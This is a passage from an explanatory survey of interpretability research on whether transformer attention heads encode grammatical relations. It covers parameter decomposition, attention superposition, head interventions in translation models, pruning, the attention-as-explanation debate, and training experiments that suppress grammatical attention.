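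This pair accounts for much of what a typical previous-word head does, and it can carry information that looks grammatical. In "The princess lost her crown", the fourth layer moves information about being female from "princess" to "lost", which the model uses to predict "her". Removing the part that writes this information made the model predict "his" instead. The model attended to "princess" because it was the previous word, and the query and key parts involved again respond to almost every token. But "princess" is also the subject of "lost", so a comparison with parsed text would count the attention as a correct subject link. A head that moves information from "blue" to "hat" could work the same way.

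In the second row, the same query part is paired with a key part that is important on only 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation and other boundaries. One head attends to boundaries many tokens back, two attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and another attends only to boundaries very close by. Information about the last boundary's position helps the model close brackets, continue lists and recognise quotations.

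Here the query part is almost the same for every word, and what the model attends to depends on the key part and the distance. In the textbook account, the query differs from word to word. A researcher looking only for a query that encodes a search for punctuation would not find one.

### "It is" and the unrelated "it"

The pairs for linking verbs come closest to a grammatical relation. A linking verb connects a subject to a description, as in "it is unusual" or "there seems to be a problem". In such sentences "it" and "there" often refer to nothing, and they affect what kind of text comes next.

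The query part is active on most linking verbs, but it usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier. In "she is", it is active but has almost no effect, because no key part in the sentence matches it. Activity alone would suggest labeling it as a part for linking verbs in general, since only the importance scores show that its effect depends on an earlier word.

Bushnaq and colleagues found two limits when they checked more text. The key part for "it" is somewhat more important when "it" refers to nothing, but it also works in "It is mine", where "it" refers to a thing. The more serious limit is that the pair often fires when the two words are unrelated. A linking verb can attend strongly to an "it" in an earlier sentence, even one far back in the passage. In the invented example "I bought it yesterday. The hat is old", we would expect a detector like this to link "is" to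 "it", although the subject of "is" is "hat".

The parameters therefore match two types of word, but they do not establish that the words belong together, which is what "subject of" means. The rule is "attend from a linking verb to an earlier *it*", and it resembles the grammatical relation because the two words usually stand close together in the same clause. The any-adjective rule from the first section has the same form. As with the "it" detector, a strong interaction between a query part for nouns and a key part for adjectives would not be enough to conclude that the model's weights contain the adjectival modifier relation.

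A part would count as evidence if its *reading* direction already carried grammatical information, such as a query part that responds to "hat" in "the old wool hat" but not in "the old man's hat". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a cleaner detector for "it is" may need a later layer or a larger model, but they leave the question open.

The researchers did find a query that depends on earlier attention, which a true modifier rule would need. Given an open angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket with probability 0.547. Attention in the second layer brings information about the open bracket to "v", and that information helps trigger queries in the third layer that match keys for opening brackets. When the researchers removed what the third layer's attention writes, the probability fell to 0.02, although the model still predicted some other kind of bracket.

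### Is a single head the right unit?

Many heads are polysemantic, as described earlier, but a single function can also be spread over several heads. In the second layer, none of the query and key parts lies entirely within one head, and attention to recent tokens involves most of the layer.

Two heads can also produce a result together that neither produces alone. Suppose that in "the old man's blue hat", one head attends from "hat" to both adjectives and brings over oldness and blueness, while a second head attends to "old" and writes the opposite of oldness. Together they correctly represent the hat as blue and not old, although neither head attends only to the noun's own adjective. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a small two-head model with this kind of cancelling, in which one head writes a prediction and the other cancels it whenever the attended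 word is not the right one.

The same work explains why a model might spread the skip-gram rules from the previous section, also called skip-trigrams, across heads. If more of these rules start from the same word than the model has heads, the model can't give each rule its own head and may have to store the rules in combinations of heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share dimensions.

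Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for it in an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. They built multi-token transcoders, which imitate a layer by means of a long list of features that can move between tokens. An encoder finds which features are active at each token. Each feature $f$ then moves according to its own mixture of the layer's attention patterns,

$$\alpha^{(f)}_{ij} = \sum_h \lambda_{f,h}\, \alpha^{h}_{ij}$$

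where the numbers $\lambda_{f,h}$ are learned and can be negative. The mixture may also include a pattern that leaves the feature where it is. Finally, a decoder turns the features that have arrived at each token into the layer's output. The mixture resembles the probe by Clark and colleagues, which also combined attention from many heads. But the probe learned its combination from a treebank, while the transcoder learns from the model's own outputs, so it has no reason to favor grammar.

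The important comparison was with a version that limited each of the 100,000 features to a single head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to match the original layer equally well, and its features attended more often between words that seemed unrelated. In a related experiment, a sparse autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two trained separately, which suggests that information is shared between layers too.

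Jermyn and colleagues called this "significant evidence of attention superposition", but only a "moderate update" in favor of the hypothesis, and they presented the results as preliminary. The comparison shows that combinations of heads describe the layer better than single heads do, but it doesn't identify a particular set of rules that the model has packed into too few heads. For instance, features for induction relied mainly on heads already known to perform it.

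Bushnaq and colleagues are careful about the term for a similar reason. They reserve "superposition" for a layer that performs more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. Spreading a job over heads can have a simpler purpose. In the second layer of their model, the heads that attend to recent tokens seem to read mostly different information from those tokens. One head's value matrix can carry only so much, so several heads with the same attention pattern can move more. (The evidence for this is weak, since the overlap between what the heads read was close to what random matrices would give.)

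Multi-token transcoders reuse the model's attention patterns, so they cannot explain why a head attends where it does. Jermyn and colleagues tried two ways to explain this. In the first, they replaced the attention layer with a much wider one made of many simple heads. They trained it to imitate the original, with a penalty on high-rank query-key and output-value matrices and, in some versions, on attention spread over many tokens. Ideally, each new head would perform one function. Some heads learned a single skip-trigram or induction, but the results were messy and the training was hard to get right.

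The other attempt paired each query feature with exactly one key feature. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of its performance, and adding more features didn't help. The team suspected that a reasonable number of one-dimensional pairs may not be enough to reproduce attention patterns. Adversarial parameter decomposition is less restrictive because any query part can interact with any key part.

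For the adjective–noun claim, this weakens negative results more than positive ones, because a combination of heads may attend from nouns to their adjectives even if no single head does. Individual heads are still worth examining. The part for linking verbs has most of its strength in one head, some in another, and very little in the other four. Attention that depends on particular words can therefore be concentrated in a few heads, even in a layer where attention to recent tokens is spread across heads.

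### How far the parameters can be read

The decomposition reproduces the model only approximately. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on unseen text, which rises to between 2.94 and 3.02 when only the necessary parts are kept, depending on the cutoff for "necessary". The original model had reached that level after about 8% to 12% of its training. Much of what it learned later is therefore missing from the kept parts, and this could well include knowledge of uncommon grammatical patterns.

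Stronger attacks also break the account. Bushnaq and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree, to measure how far the predictions moved from the original ones. The divergence was 0.83 after a 20-step attack and 40.2 after a 320-step attack. They don't think a good account must survive every attack, because a strong enough attack can add up tiny amounts of interference from parts that play no real role. But they have no rule for how much resistance is enough.

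The size of the helper network is another obstacle. Its stated dimensions imply roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. That model is tiny by current standards, and the team examined only a few behaviors in it, mostly in one layer. They say they have "barely scratched the surface" of its attention. Nobody has yet used the method to search for a relation between adjectives and nouns, and a four-layer model might not represent that relation well enough for a search to be informative. Complete explanations of large models have also become a lower priority at Anthropic, whose interpretability team now favors work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

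Even a perfect list of parts would not show which parts work together. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses large weights between components that never interact on real text. Such weights can arise because many components share the limited dimensions of the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections between features went unused across millions of tokens. Adversarial parameter decomposition tests whether the model needs each part, but does not test each pair of parts. A strong interaction between a noun part and an adjective part could therefore be a side effect of sharing those dimensions. Checking this would require running the model on text and removing that interaction.

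## Interventions: whether the model uses what a head attends to

The last of the four claims from the first section is that the model uses what a head attends to. Researchers test this by changing the head in a working model and measuring how the predictions change.

### Attending, needing and benefiting

Two translation studies by the same team give the clearest version of this test. Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, changed attention weights directly. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, applied the method to larger models and distinguished three things:

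- A head attends to a relation if it gives the related word a high average attention weight.
- The model needs the head to do so if accuracy falls when researchers set that weight to 0.01.
- The model would benefit if the head did so more strongly, which is the case if accuracy rises when researchers set the weight to 0.99.

The method changes the scores before the softmax. Suppose token $i$ should give a total weight of $C$ to a group of $n$ tokens, divided equally among them. Let $S$ be the sum of $e^{s_{im}}$ over all the other tokens. The new score $\tilde{s}$ of each token in the group must satisfy

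$$\frac{n\,e^{\tilde{s}}}{n\,e^{\tilde{s}} + S} = C, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde{s} = \log \frac{C\,S}{n\,(1-C)}$$

The other tokens keep their scores, so they share the remaining $1 - C$ in the same proportions as before. In the hand-made head from the first section, setting the total weight from "creature" to its two adjectives gives these results:

| Total weight on the adjectives | a | fluffy | blue | creature | Fluffiness added to "creature" |
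|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 (unchanged) | 0.055 | 0.459 | 0.459 | 0.027 | 0.459 |
| 0.01 | 0.663 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.327 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.003 | 0.495 |

The low setting removes nearly all the fluffiness. The high setting adds very little, because the head was already close to its limit. A head can therefore be necessary to a model's behavior even when strengthening it has little effect.

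In a trained model, both settings also change the attention to other words. At 0.99 the head loses the information it was getting from them, and at 0.01 it gets more. Mąka and colleagues therefore disregarded any fall in accuracy at 0.99 and any rise at 0.01.

### Pronouns and the nouns they refer to

The 2024 study tested how models translate "it" into German, where the right pronoun depends on the gender of the noun that "it" refers to (the antecedent). Like the modifier relation, this requires the model to link two words at varying distances, but it is not a dependency relation, and the antecedent is often in an earlier sentence. The test set has 12,000 examples, each with several translations that differ only in the pronoun. The model is correct if it gives the highest probability to the translation with the right pronoun.

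Mąka and colleagues used two translation models, OPUS-MT and a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. Both have an encoder and a decoder, and the decoder writes the German. The team adapted the models to use earlier sentences, then changed one head at a time. The next table shows OPUS-MT's percent accuracy when one of three heads gave a weight of 0.99 to the word named.

| Earlier sentences | Unchanged | d-6-4, to the German antecedent | d-6-7, to the German antecedent | c-5-1, to the English pronoun |
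|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5 | 87.2 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| 1 | 78.4 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 79.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 | 81.6 |

Here d-6-4 is the fourth head in the sixth decoder layer, and "c" marks heads that attend from the decoder to the encoder. The first two heads attend to different positions because the decoder predicts the antecedent at one position and reads it as input at the next. The first row covers only examples with the antecedent in the same sentence, so it is not comparable with the other rows.

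Head d-6-4 passes all three tests. It attends to the antecedent, and accuracy falls by more than 10 points at 0.01 and rises by more than 5 at 0.99. For other heads, the tests disagree:

| Head | Attention from a pronoun to | Attends? | At 0.01 | At 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT e-6-1 | English antecedent | yes | accuracy falls | gain of 1.6 points in one version, none in the others |
| NLLB-200 e-12-4 | English antecedent | yes | no effect | no effect |
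| NLLB-200 d-10-6 | German antecedent | no | no clear effect | gain of 2 to 3 points |

Attention weights can mislead studies that rely on them. In the German test, e-12-4 was the only encoder head in NLLB-200 that attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, which made it the obvious candidate for a pronoun head, but changing it had no effect. When the same model translated into French, several encoder heads attended to the antecedent, and changing them had no effect either. These heads may serve some other purpose in translation. French also left less room for improvement, since the model was already right about 92% of the time.

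Observing when a head attends is a poor substitute for changing the head. The team also measured whether a head attended more strongly in examples that the model got right. Some heads showed little correlation, but changing them had a large effect.

### The same test in language models

Today's language models have far more heads. Testing ten relations in every head of EuroLLM 9B takes 13,440 runs, or about 5,800 hours on a single graphics processor for the German pronoun test alone. In the 2026 study, Maka and colleagues first used gradients to find promising heads. They computed how the loss responds to each attention weight, the quantity $g_i \cdot v_j$ from the theory section, and then changed only the top 3% of head–relation pairs. This cut the time to 175 hours. They had to average the gradients over many examples, because the gradient for a single example could change sign as the weight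 changed.

The team studied how four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters translate from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Gains were again modest. In EuroLLM 1.7B, making head 21-15 attend to the English pronoun raised accuracy on German pronouns by 3.6 points from a baseline of 83.1%.

Many heads attended strongly to a relation, but raising their attention weight on it to 0.99 did not improve accuracy. These heads may already have been contributing as much as they could, in which case reducing their attention should lower accuracy. Maka and colleagues tested this on two such heads in EuroLLM 1.7B by setting the weight to eleven values between 0.01 and 0.99. Accuracy did not change significantly at any of them. The model therefore doesn't need these heads to attend to the relation, at least while its other heads are intact. The researchers suspect that the heads are redundant,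 since others attend to the same relation.

A gain at 0.99 does not show that a head specialises in the relation either, because some heads improved accuracy when the team made them attend along quite different relations for different languages and translation problems.

Attending to the wrong word can even help the model. The team also used sentences like the one about Mary and John in an earlier section, where the model has to complete "John gave the bottle to" with "Mary". Making a head attend to the wrong name produced the biggest improvement, a 57% increase in the model's preference for the right one. Perhaps this head lowers the probability of the word it attends to, like the copy suppression head in GPT-2. Similarly, a model could benefit from attention between "hat" and "old" in "the old man's hat" if the head's output marked the hat as *not* old.

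### How many heads can go

Pruning studies from 2019 asked a broader question, namely how many heads a model can do without. Voita and colleagues multiplied the output of each head by a gate and penalised the model for every gate it kept open:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(\text{gate } h \text{ is open})$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. They started from a trained English–Russian model and trained its encoder further along with the gates, keeping the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the lost heads. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the model's BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points. In a second model, trained on film subtitles, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25 points.

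The heads that remained longest in the subtitle model mostly had recognisable functions. Some attended to a neighbouring word, some followed a grammatical relation, and one attended to the rarest words in the sentence. When 17 heads were left, at least one still performed each function the researchers had identified. People often cite this result as evidence that models rely on syntactic heads.

However, it provides no evidence about adjectives, because no adjective head in the subtitle model beat the positional baseline clearly enough to count as syntactic. The syntactic heads that survived in that model tracked other relations, such as subjects and objects.

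Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English–French translation model, they removed each of the 96 encoder heads in turn, and only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly. Four of those improved it. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they could reduce any single layer to one head without significantly hurting performance.

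But removing many heads together may hurt performance even when removing almost any one of them does not. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% from the translation model and about 40% from BERT before performance dropped sharply.

Further training also has a large effect. With about 80% of the encoder heads pruned, the model of Michel and colleagues fell from 36 BLEU to around 30, while that of Voita and colleagues lost only 0.15 BLEU at nearly the same level of pruning. The models and languages differ, but much of the gap probably comes from Voita and colleagues training their model as they pruned it. During that training, the remaining heads took over some functions of the pruned ones, and positional heads began to track grammatical relations too. Their result therefore shows how few heads a model can learn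 to manage with, rather than how few it was using before pruning.

BLEU is also a coarse measure of grammar. If removing a head made a model attach a few adjectives to the wrong nouns, most of the words in its translations would still be correct. In their 2026 study, Maka and colleagues avoid general translation scores for a similar reason: only a few words in a sentence may depend on context.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

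Another debate began in 2019 over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they mostly do not. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. One network correctly classified a film review as negative and gave a high weight to "waste" in "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then found a very different set of weights, emphasising "was", that gave practically the same output. Randomly shuffling the weights typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

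They also compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. In the recurrent network, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the task. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before attention, it was 0.48 to 0.84. A likely reason is that the recurrent network had already mixed information from neighbouring words into each word's vector, so it mattered less which word received the weight. Transformers also mix information between words at every layer.

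Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had chosen replacement weights separately for each text, without finding a model that would produce them. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Some of the tasks did not need learned attention weights. With equal weights on all words, a news-topic classifier scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned weights (1 is perfect).

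Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions with different attention weights. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the originals, they used both sets in a simpler network that did not model relations between words.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
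| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 |

The original weights were clearly better on two of these three tasks and no better on the third. A 2022 study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, found a further limit when it failed to train such alternative models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. These two tasks depend more on how particular words relate to each other, so they are closer to grammar than judging the tone of a review is.

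For transformers, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the weight is only one of two factors. What token $j$ contributes to token $i$ is the weighted vector $\alpha_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$, so they proposed measuring its length:

$$\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a separator whose transformed vector has length 0.1, and 0.1 to "old", whose transformed vector has length 2. The separator contributes a vector of length 0.09, while "old" contributes one of length 0.2 with only one-ninth of the separator's weight. This generalizes the point Clark and colleagues made about BERT's separators. Length is an incomplete measure, because later layers may not use a long vector's direction, and the contributions of two tokens can cancel.

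*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives another example of attention weights that don't show whether a model uses what it attends to. The model was instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where it was most inclined to use the word, its average attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 when it obeyed and 0.011 when it failed. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way. These are averages over all heads, so a few heads could still have differed between the two outcomes.

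The dispute settles that attention weights alone cannot establish that the model uses a grammatical relation. It has no bearing on whether a head's weights coincide with that relation, which is a question about the weights themselves. It also shows why a claim of use cannot be refuted, as is commonly attempted, by changing the weights and finding that the prediction stays the same. In the theory section's example, fluffiness helps to predict "purred" after "a fluffy blue creature", but blueness does not. Moving the weight on "blue" to the article "a" would leave that prediction unchanged, yet the same change could matter a great deal in a sentence about colours. A test of use therefore needs sentences in which the relation affects the answer.

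### How ablation can mislead

Removing a head can make it seem less important than it is. Suppose two heads both carry blueness to "hat", and either one is enough. Removing either head alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. In the smallest Pythia model, Rivière and Trott ablated their two modifier heads separately and together. At step 2,000 of training, ablating both did far more damage than ablating either one. By the end of training, ablating head (3,2) alone did nearly as much damage as ablating both.

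But compensation has limits. Mąka and colleagues raised the attention of their most promising heads in pairs and compared the joint gain with the sum of the separate gains. If two heads had the same effect, raising the second would add nothing. The overlap, measured as the shortfall from that sum, was below 30%. With an overlap of 20%, for example, two heads that gain 5 and 3 points separately would gain 6.4 together. These heads were therefore largely complementary, but the team chose them because strengthening them helped, so other heads may overlap more.

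Ablation can also make a head seem more important for grammar than it is, because it removes everything the head does. If one head linked adjectives to nouns and also joined the pieces of long words, removing it would hurt predictions about adjectives partly because the model could no longer combine the pieces of long adjectives. Mąka and colleagues also tried disabling heads by giving every word the same weight. This had a similar effect to the 0.01 setting, but they could not tell from it which of a head's relations was responsible. Changing the weight for only one relation avoids this problem.

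Random removals are a useful control. In *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025), removing the 1% of attention and feed-forward components most sensitive to hierarchical grammar had about the same effect on accuracy for Italian sentences as removing randomly chosen components. Without that comparison, the drop in accuracy could have been mistaken for evidence that the selected components specialize in grammar.

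Testing interventions on sentences without the relation is just as important. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports a search for features that respond to ungrammatical sentences. As expected, removing these features raised the probability of ungrammatical sentences more than removing random features did. But in most cases it also affected well-formed sentences, often by a similar amount. The features carried information about grammatical errors along with much else that the model needed.

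Swapping a head's output between two nearly identical sentences is more selective than removing it, because anything the head does equally in both stays the same. Kumon and Yanaka used this method to find the three Pythia-1B heads, described earlier, that carry information about question words. They then multiplied these heads' outputs by factors between 0.8 and 1.5 and tested the model on sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Accuracy rose steadily with the factor for most question-word patterns that had room to improve, but did not noticeably improve for several other kinds of grammar, such as quantifiers and the rules for words like "any". This is some of the best recent evidence that a current type of model uses particular heads for a grammatical dependency. However, scaling changes each head's entire output, so it does not isolate the effect of attention to one word.

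### Attention heads and feed-forward blocks

Even a necessary head may perform only a small part of the model's grammatical processing. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared attention with the feed-forward (MLP) blocks using ten kinds of sentence transformation, such as changing "The teacher graded the exams" to "The exams were graded by the teacher".

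In a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, they set the output of one component at a time to zero, either a single attention head or a whole feed-forward block. They then measured how much the probability of the correct next token $t^*$ fell, choosing a token that marks the transformation:

$$\Delta p^{(c)} = p_{\text{intact}}(t^*) - p_{\text{without } c}(t^*)$$

Chen and colleagues add up these effects and attribute 65% of the total to feed-forward blocks and 35% to attention. Several heads contributed to each transformation, but none was indispensable. The probability of the correct token stayed near zero until about layer 20, then rose steeply in the last third of the network.

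The design probably favours the feed-forward blocks. The researchers removed each layer's single feed-forward block whole, but removed its many heads one at a time. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone has little effect, so the sum of the individual effects misses most of their joint contribution. Removing all of a layer's heads at once would be a fairer comparison. The percentages are therefore only a rough measure of the effects of removing components one at a time in this task.

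Attention heads and feed-forward blocks also have different functions, so a larger share for one doesn't make the other less necessary. Only attention can move information from one token to another. Kumon and Yanaka describe a sequence in which early feed-forward blocks encode the grammatical role of a question word, attention heads in the middle layers carry that information to the verb, and later feed-forward blocks turn it into a prediction. An adjective head could fit into a similar sequence. Earlier feed-forward blocks would determine which noun "old" describes, the head would carry the meaning of "old" to "hat", and later feed-forward blocks would determine which words an old hat makes likely.

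### An intervention for adjectives

The recent experiments on pronouns and question words suggest a direct test of a noun-to-adjective head. It uses a question about which thing was old, as in the earlier design for test sentences:

| First sentence | Change to the attention from "hat" to "old" | "The one that was old was the …" |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the man's old hat. | set to 0.01 | "hat" should become less likely |
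| She saw the old man's hat. | set to 0.99 | "hat" should become more likely, which is an error |

The second row is the more demanding test. If the head passes on the adjective's meaning, forcing it to attend to the wrong adjective should make the model treat the hat as old. General damage to the model could also make "hat" less likely in the first row, but it probably would not cause this specific error.

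Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Changing how strongly "hat" attends to "saw" by the same amount shows how much any disturbance affects the answer. Changing all the candidate heads together shows whether the other heads were compensating for the one changed. If even that has no effect, the model may not store the adjective's meaning at "hat". It could instead attend to "old" when it processes the question and compute the answer there.

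## Training experiments: heads tracked, blocked and given a relation

Changing a head in a trained model can show whether the model relies on that head, but not whether it had to learn such a head, because a model without one might have learned another way to do the same job. To test that, researchers change how the model is trained. They have penalised attention between grammatically linked words, altered the training text, and trained a head directly on the grammatical relation.

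### A sudden rise in grammatical attention

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* follows BERT-base through training from three random starting points. At each checkpoint, the researchers picked the best head for every dependency relation, much as Clark and colleagues had done, and counted how many governors these heads found in 1,000 Wall Street Journal documents. They tested grammar separately with BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs with one acceptable sentence each, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes a pair if it scores the acceptable sentence higher, so guessing gives 50%.

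The share of governors found rose almost entirely within one brief window, as the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. BLiMP accuracy began to climb shortly after that rise, while the loss was still falling. The average weight between linked words rose just as abruptly, so the jump was not a side effect of counting only the largest weight from each word.

This order fits the idea that a model first learns to attend along grammatical links and then uses them, but it doesn't show that the later development depends on the earlier one. A second comparison, of 25 published BERT models that differ only in their random seed, doesn't support the idea, because the models whose heads found more governors were no better at BLiMP or at predicting words.

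### Penalising attention between linked words

To test for a causal effect, the team trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{linked}} \Big( \max_h \alpha^h_{ij} + \max_h \alpha^h_{ji} \Big)$$

The sum runs over all pairs of words that an automatic parser links. For each direction, it counts only the largest attention weight from any head in the model. Training reduces attention between linked words when $\lambda$ is positive and increases it when $\lambda$ is negative. The team used $\lambda = 0.001$ to suppress this attention. A single link then adds at most 0.002 to the loss, but a 512-token passage contains several hundred links.

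| Attention between linked words | Loss after 100,000 steps | BLiMP (%) | Loss after 300,000 steps | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left alone | 1.77 | 74 | 1.55 | 75 |
| encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74 | 2.17 | 77 |
| penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67 | 1.76 | 62 |
| penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75 | 1.55 | 76 |

Penalising the links throughout training lowered BLiMP accuracy by 7 points at the earlier checkpoint and 13 at the later one, although the later scores have standard errors of 5 points. The models still did better than guessing, so they could handle part of the test without this kind of attention. They nearly caught up with ordinary models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which the team trained each model further. After 300,000 steps they averaged 73%, compared with 74%.

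Encouraging the links did not clearly improve grammar and made predictions much worse. The loss was 0.62 higher at both checkpoints, so these models typically gave the correct word only a little over half the probability that ordinary models gave it. Increasing attention along grammatical links therefore does not by itself improve a model, even though removing that attention harms it.

The penalty also fails to separate grammar from position. In "a blue hat" it discourages every head from attending from "hat" to "blue", including a head that always attends to the previous word. Many grammatically linked words are neighbours, so the penalty suppresses local attention in general. The penalised models attended less to nearby words, and from about step 6,000 they improved quickly at using long stretches of context, which the researchers call an alternative strategy. They acknowledge that the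 penalty may have affected something closely associated with grammatical attention rather than that attention itself.

Some of the damage to grammar could therefore come from losing local attention. A useful control would penalise attention between neighbouring words that no dependency relation links, such as "fluffy" and "blue" in "a fluffy blue creature". The penalty also covers all dependency relations together, so the results can't show whether a model needs attention between adjectives and nouns in particular.

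### Blocking the links for a short time

Models trained with the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps developed grammatical attention earlier than ordinary models, and with a larger jump. Their loss after 100,000 steps was slightly lower, at 1.75 against 1.77. The paper's abstract says that brief suppression improves model quality, but the advantage had disappeared by 300,000 steps. The researchers also picked 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, and picking the best result in this way tends to exaggerate a small gain.

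If the team kept the penalty in place until the model had adopted the alternative strategy, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even after they removed the penalty. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the switch to that strategy. The first few thousand steps can thus determine whether a model develops these heads, at least over the length of training studied. One possible reason, described in the theory section, is that an early preference for some tokens strengthens itself.

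### Left-to-right models and human reading

Aoyama and Wilcox asked whether such heads make a model's predictions more like those of human readers. People slow down at words they don't expect. Researchers therefore measure a word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives it, and check how much this improves a statistical prediction of reading times:

$$\Delta LL = LL_{\text{with surprisal}} - LL_{\text{without surprisal}}$$

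$LL$ is the log-likelihood of the reading times, and both versions already account for word length and frequency. The improvement grows early in a model's training, peaks and then usually shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

An earlier explanation placed this peak at about 2 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and Wilcox compared Pythia models with small GPT-2 models they trained themselves, using different batch sizes to change when specialised heads appeared. In three of four reading datasets, the peak came around the time heads began to follow dependency relations and induction heads emerged, even though that time varied widely between models.

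They could not trace the later decline to particular heads. They removed heads one at a time and calculated 200 correlations between how specialised a head was and how its removal changed the fit to reading times. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and their signs conflicted. Removing heads that followed grammatical links tended to improve the fit in the small GPT-2 models, but the pattern was generally reversed in Pythia.

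Aoyama and Wilcox then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a similar penalty on attention between linked words. By the end of training, the heads identified almost no governors. BLiMP accuracy also fell, and more so under the stronger penalty, so the effect on grammar isn't limited to BERT. However, the models' fit to reading times tended to improve.

This counts against treating grammatical heads as evidence that a model processes sentences as people do, but it doesn't mean that people read without using grammar. Smaller models and models restricted to short contexts also tend to fit reading times better, so the penalty might help simply by weakening the model in a way that resembles human limits. Aoyama and Wilcox call their results on what causes the decline "somewhat inconclusive".

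### Changing the text the model learns from

Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, changed the training text instead of using a penalty that acts on attention directly. They studied function words (determiners, auxiliaries, prepositions and conjunctions). These words are very frequent, each goes with particular kinds of phrase, and they usually stand at the edge of a phrase. Yang and colleagues made versions of Wikipedia that disrupted these properties and trained GPT-2 small from scratch three times on each.

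They altered the BLiMP sentences to match each version and left out items in which a function word determines the answer. In the table, lower entropy means fewer heads specialise in attending to function words.

| Function words in the training text | Example | BLiMP (%) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | a dog is happily chasing another dog in the garden | 72.7 | 2.74 |
| only five different words | the dog will happily chasing the dog at the garden | 70.9 | 2.87 |
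| ten invented words for each real one | thi dog wist happily chasing que dog ap tho garden | 69.7 | 3.53 |
| moved next to their governors | a dog happily is chasing another dog the in garden | 69.7 | 4.02 |
| chosen to fit only the next word | by dog in happily chasing by dog at will garden | 67.4 | 3.60 |
| shuffled at random | by dog in happily chasing at dog by will garden | 67.0 | 3.64 |
| removed | dog happily chasing dog garden | 60.7 | not measured |

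The team calculated the entropy by finding the head that attended most consistently to function words in each BLiMP category, then measuring how widely these heads were spread among the model's 144 heads. An entropy of 2.74 bits corresponds to an even spread over about 7 heads, and 4.02 bits to about 16.

The accuracy results fit the gradient argument from the theory section. Shuffled function words keep their positions and overall frequency, but attending to them no longer reveals what kind of phrase they belong to, so training is less likely to produce heads that focus on them. The model trained on natural text also lost more accuracy than any model trained on shuffled text when the team deleted function words from the test sentences.

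The evidence about heads is weaker. The three runs on natural text had entropies of 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits, and in the third run three of the five altered texts gave more concentrated attention than the natural text. Two of the altered languages may also have been too hard to learn. A model picking out sentences in its own language from seven options succeeded 16% of the time with shuffled words and 6% with invented words, compared with 14% for guessing.

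The head score also counts attention to any function word, even one that doesn't belong with the attending word. A head that attended from "hat" to another noun's article would score as high as one that attended to the article of "hat". So the experiment tests whether heads specialise in a class of words. An adjective head could pass the same kind of test by attending to any adjective.

A similar experiment could test adjectives more directly. One version of the training text would place every adjective right before its noun, and another would often put other words between them. If models learn modifier heads because adjectives are often separated from their nouns, such heads should be more common in models trained on the second version. Both models would need the same test sentences, including phrases such as "the small business loan", where the adjective's governor may not be the nearest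 noun.

### Training one head to find governors

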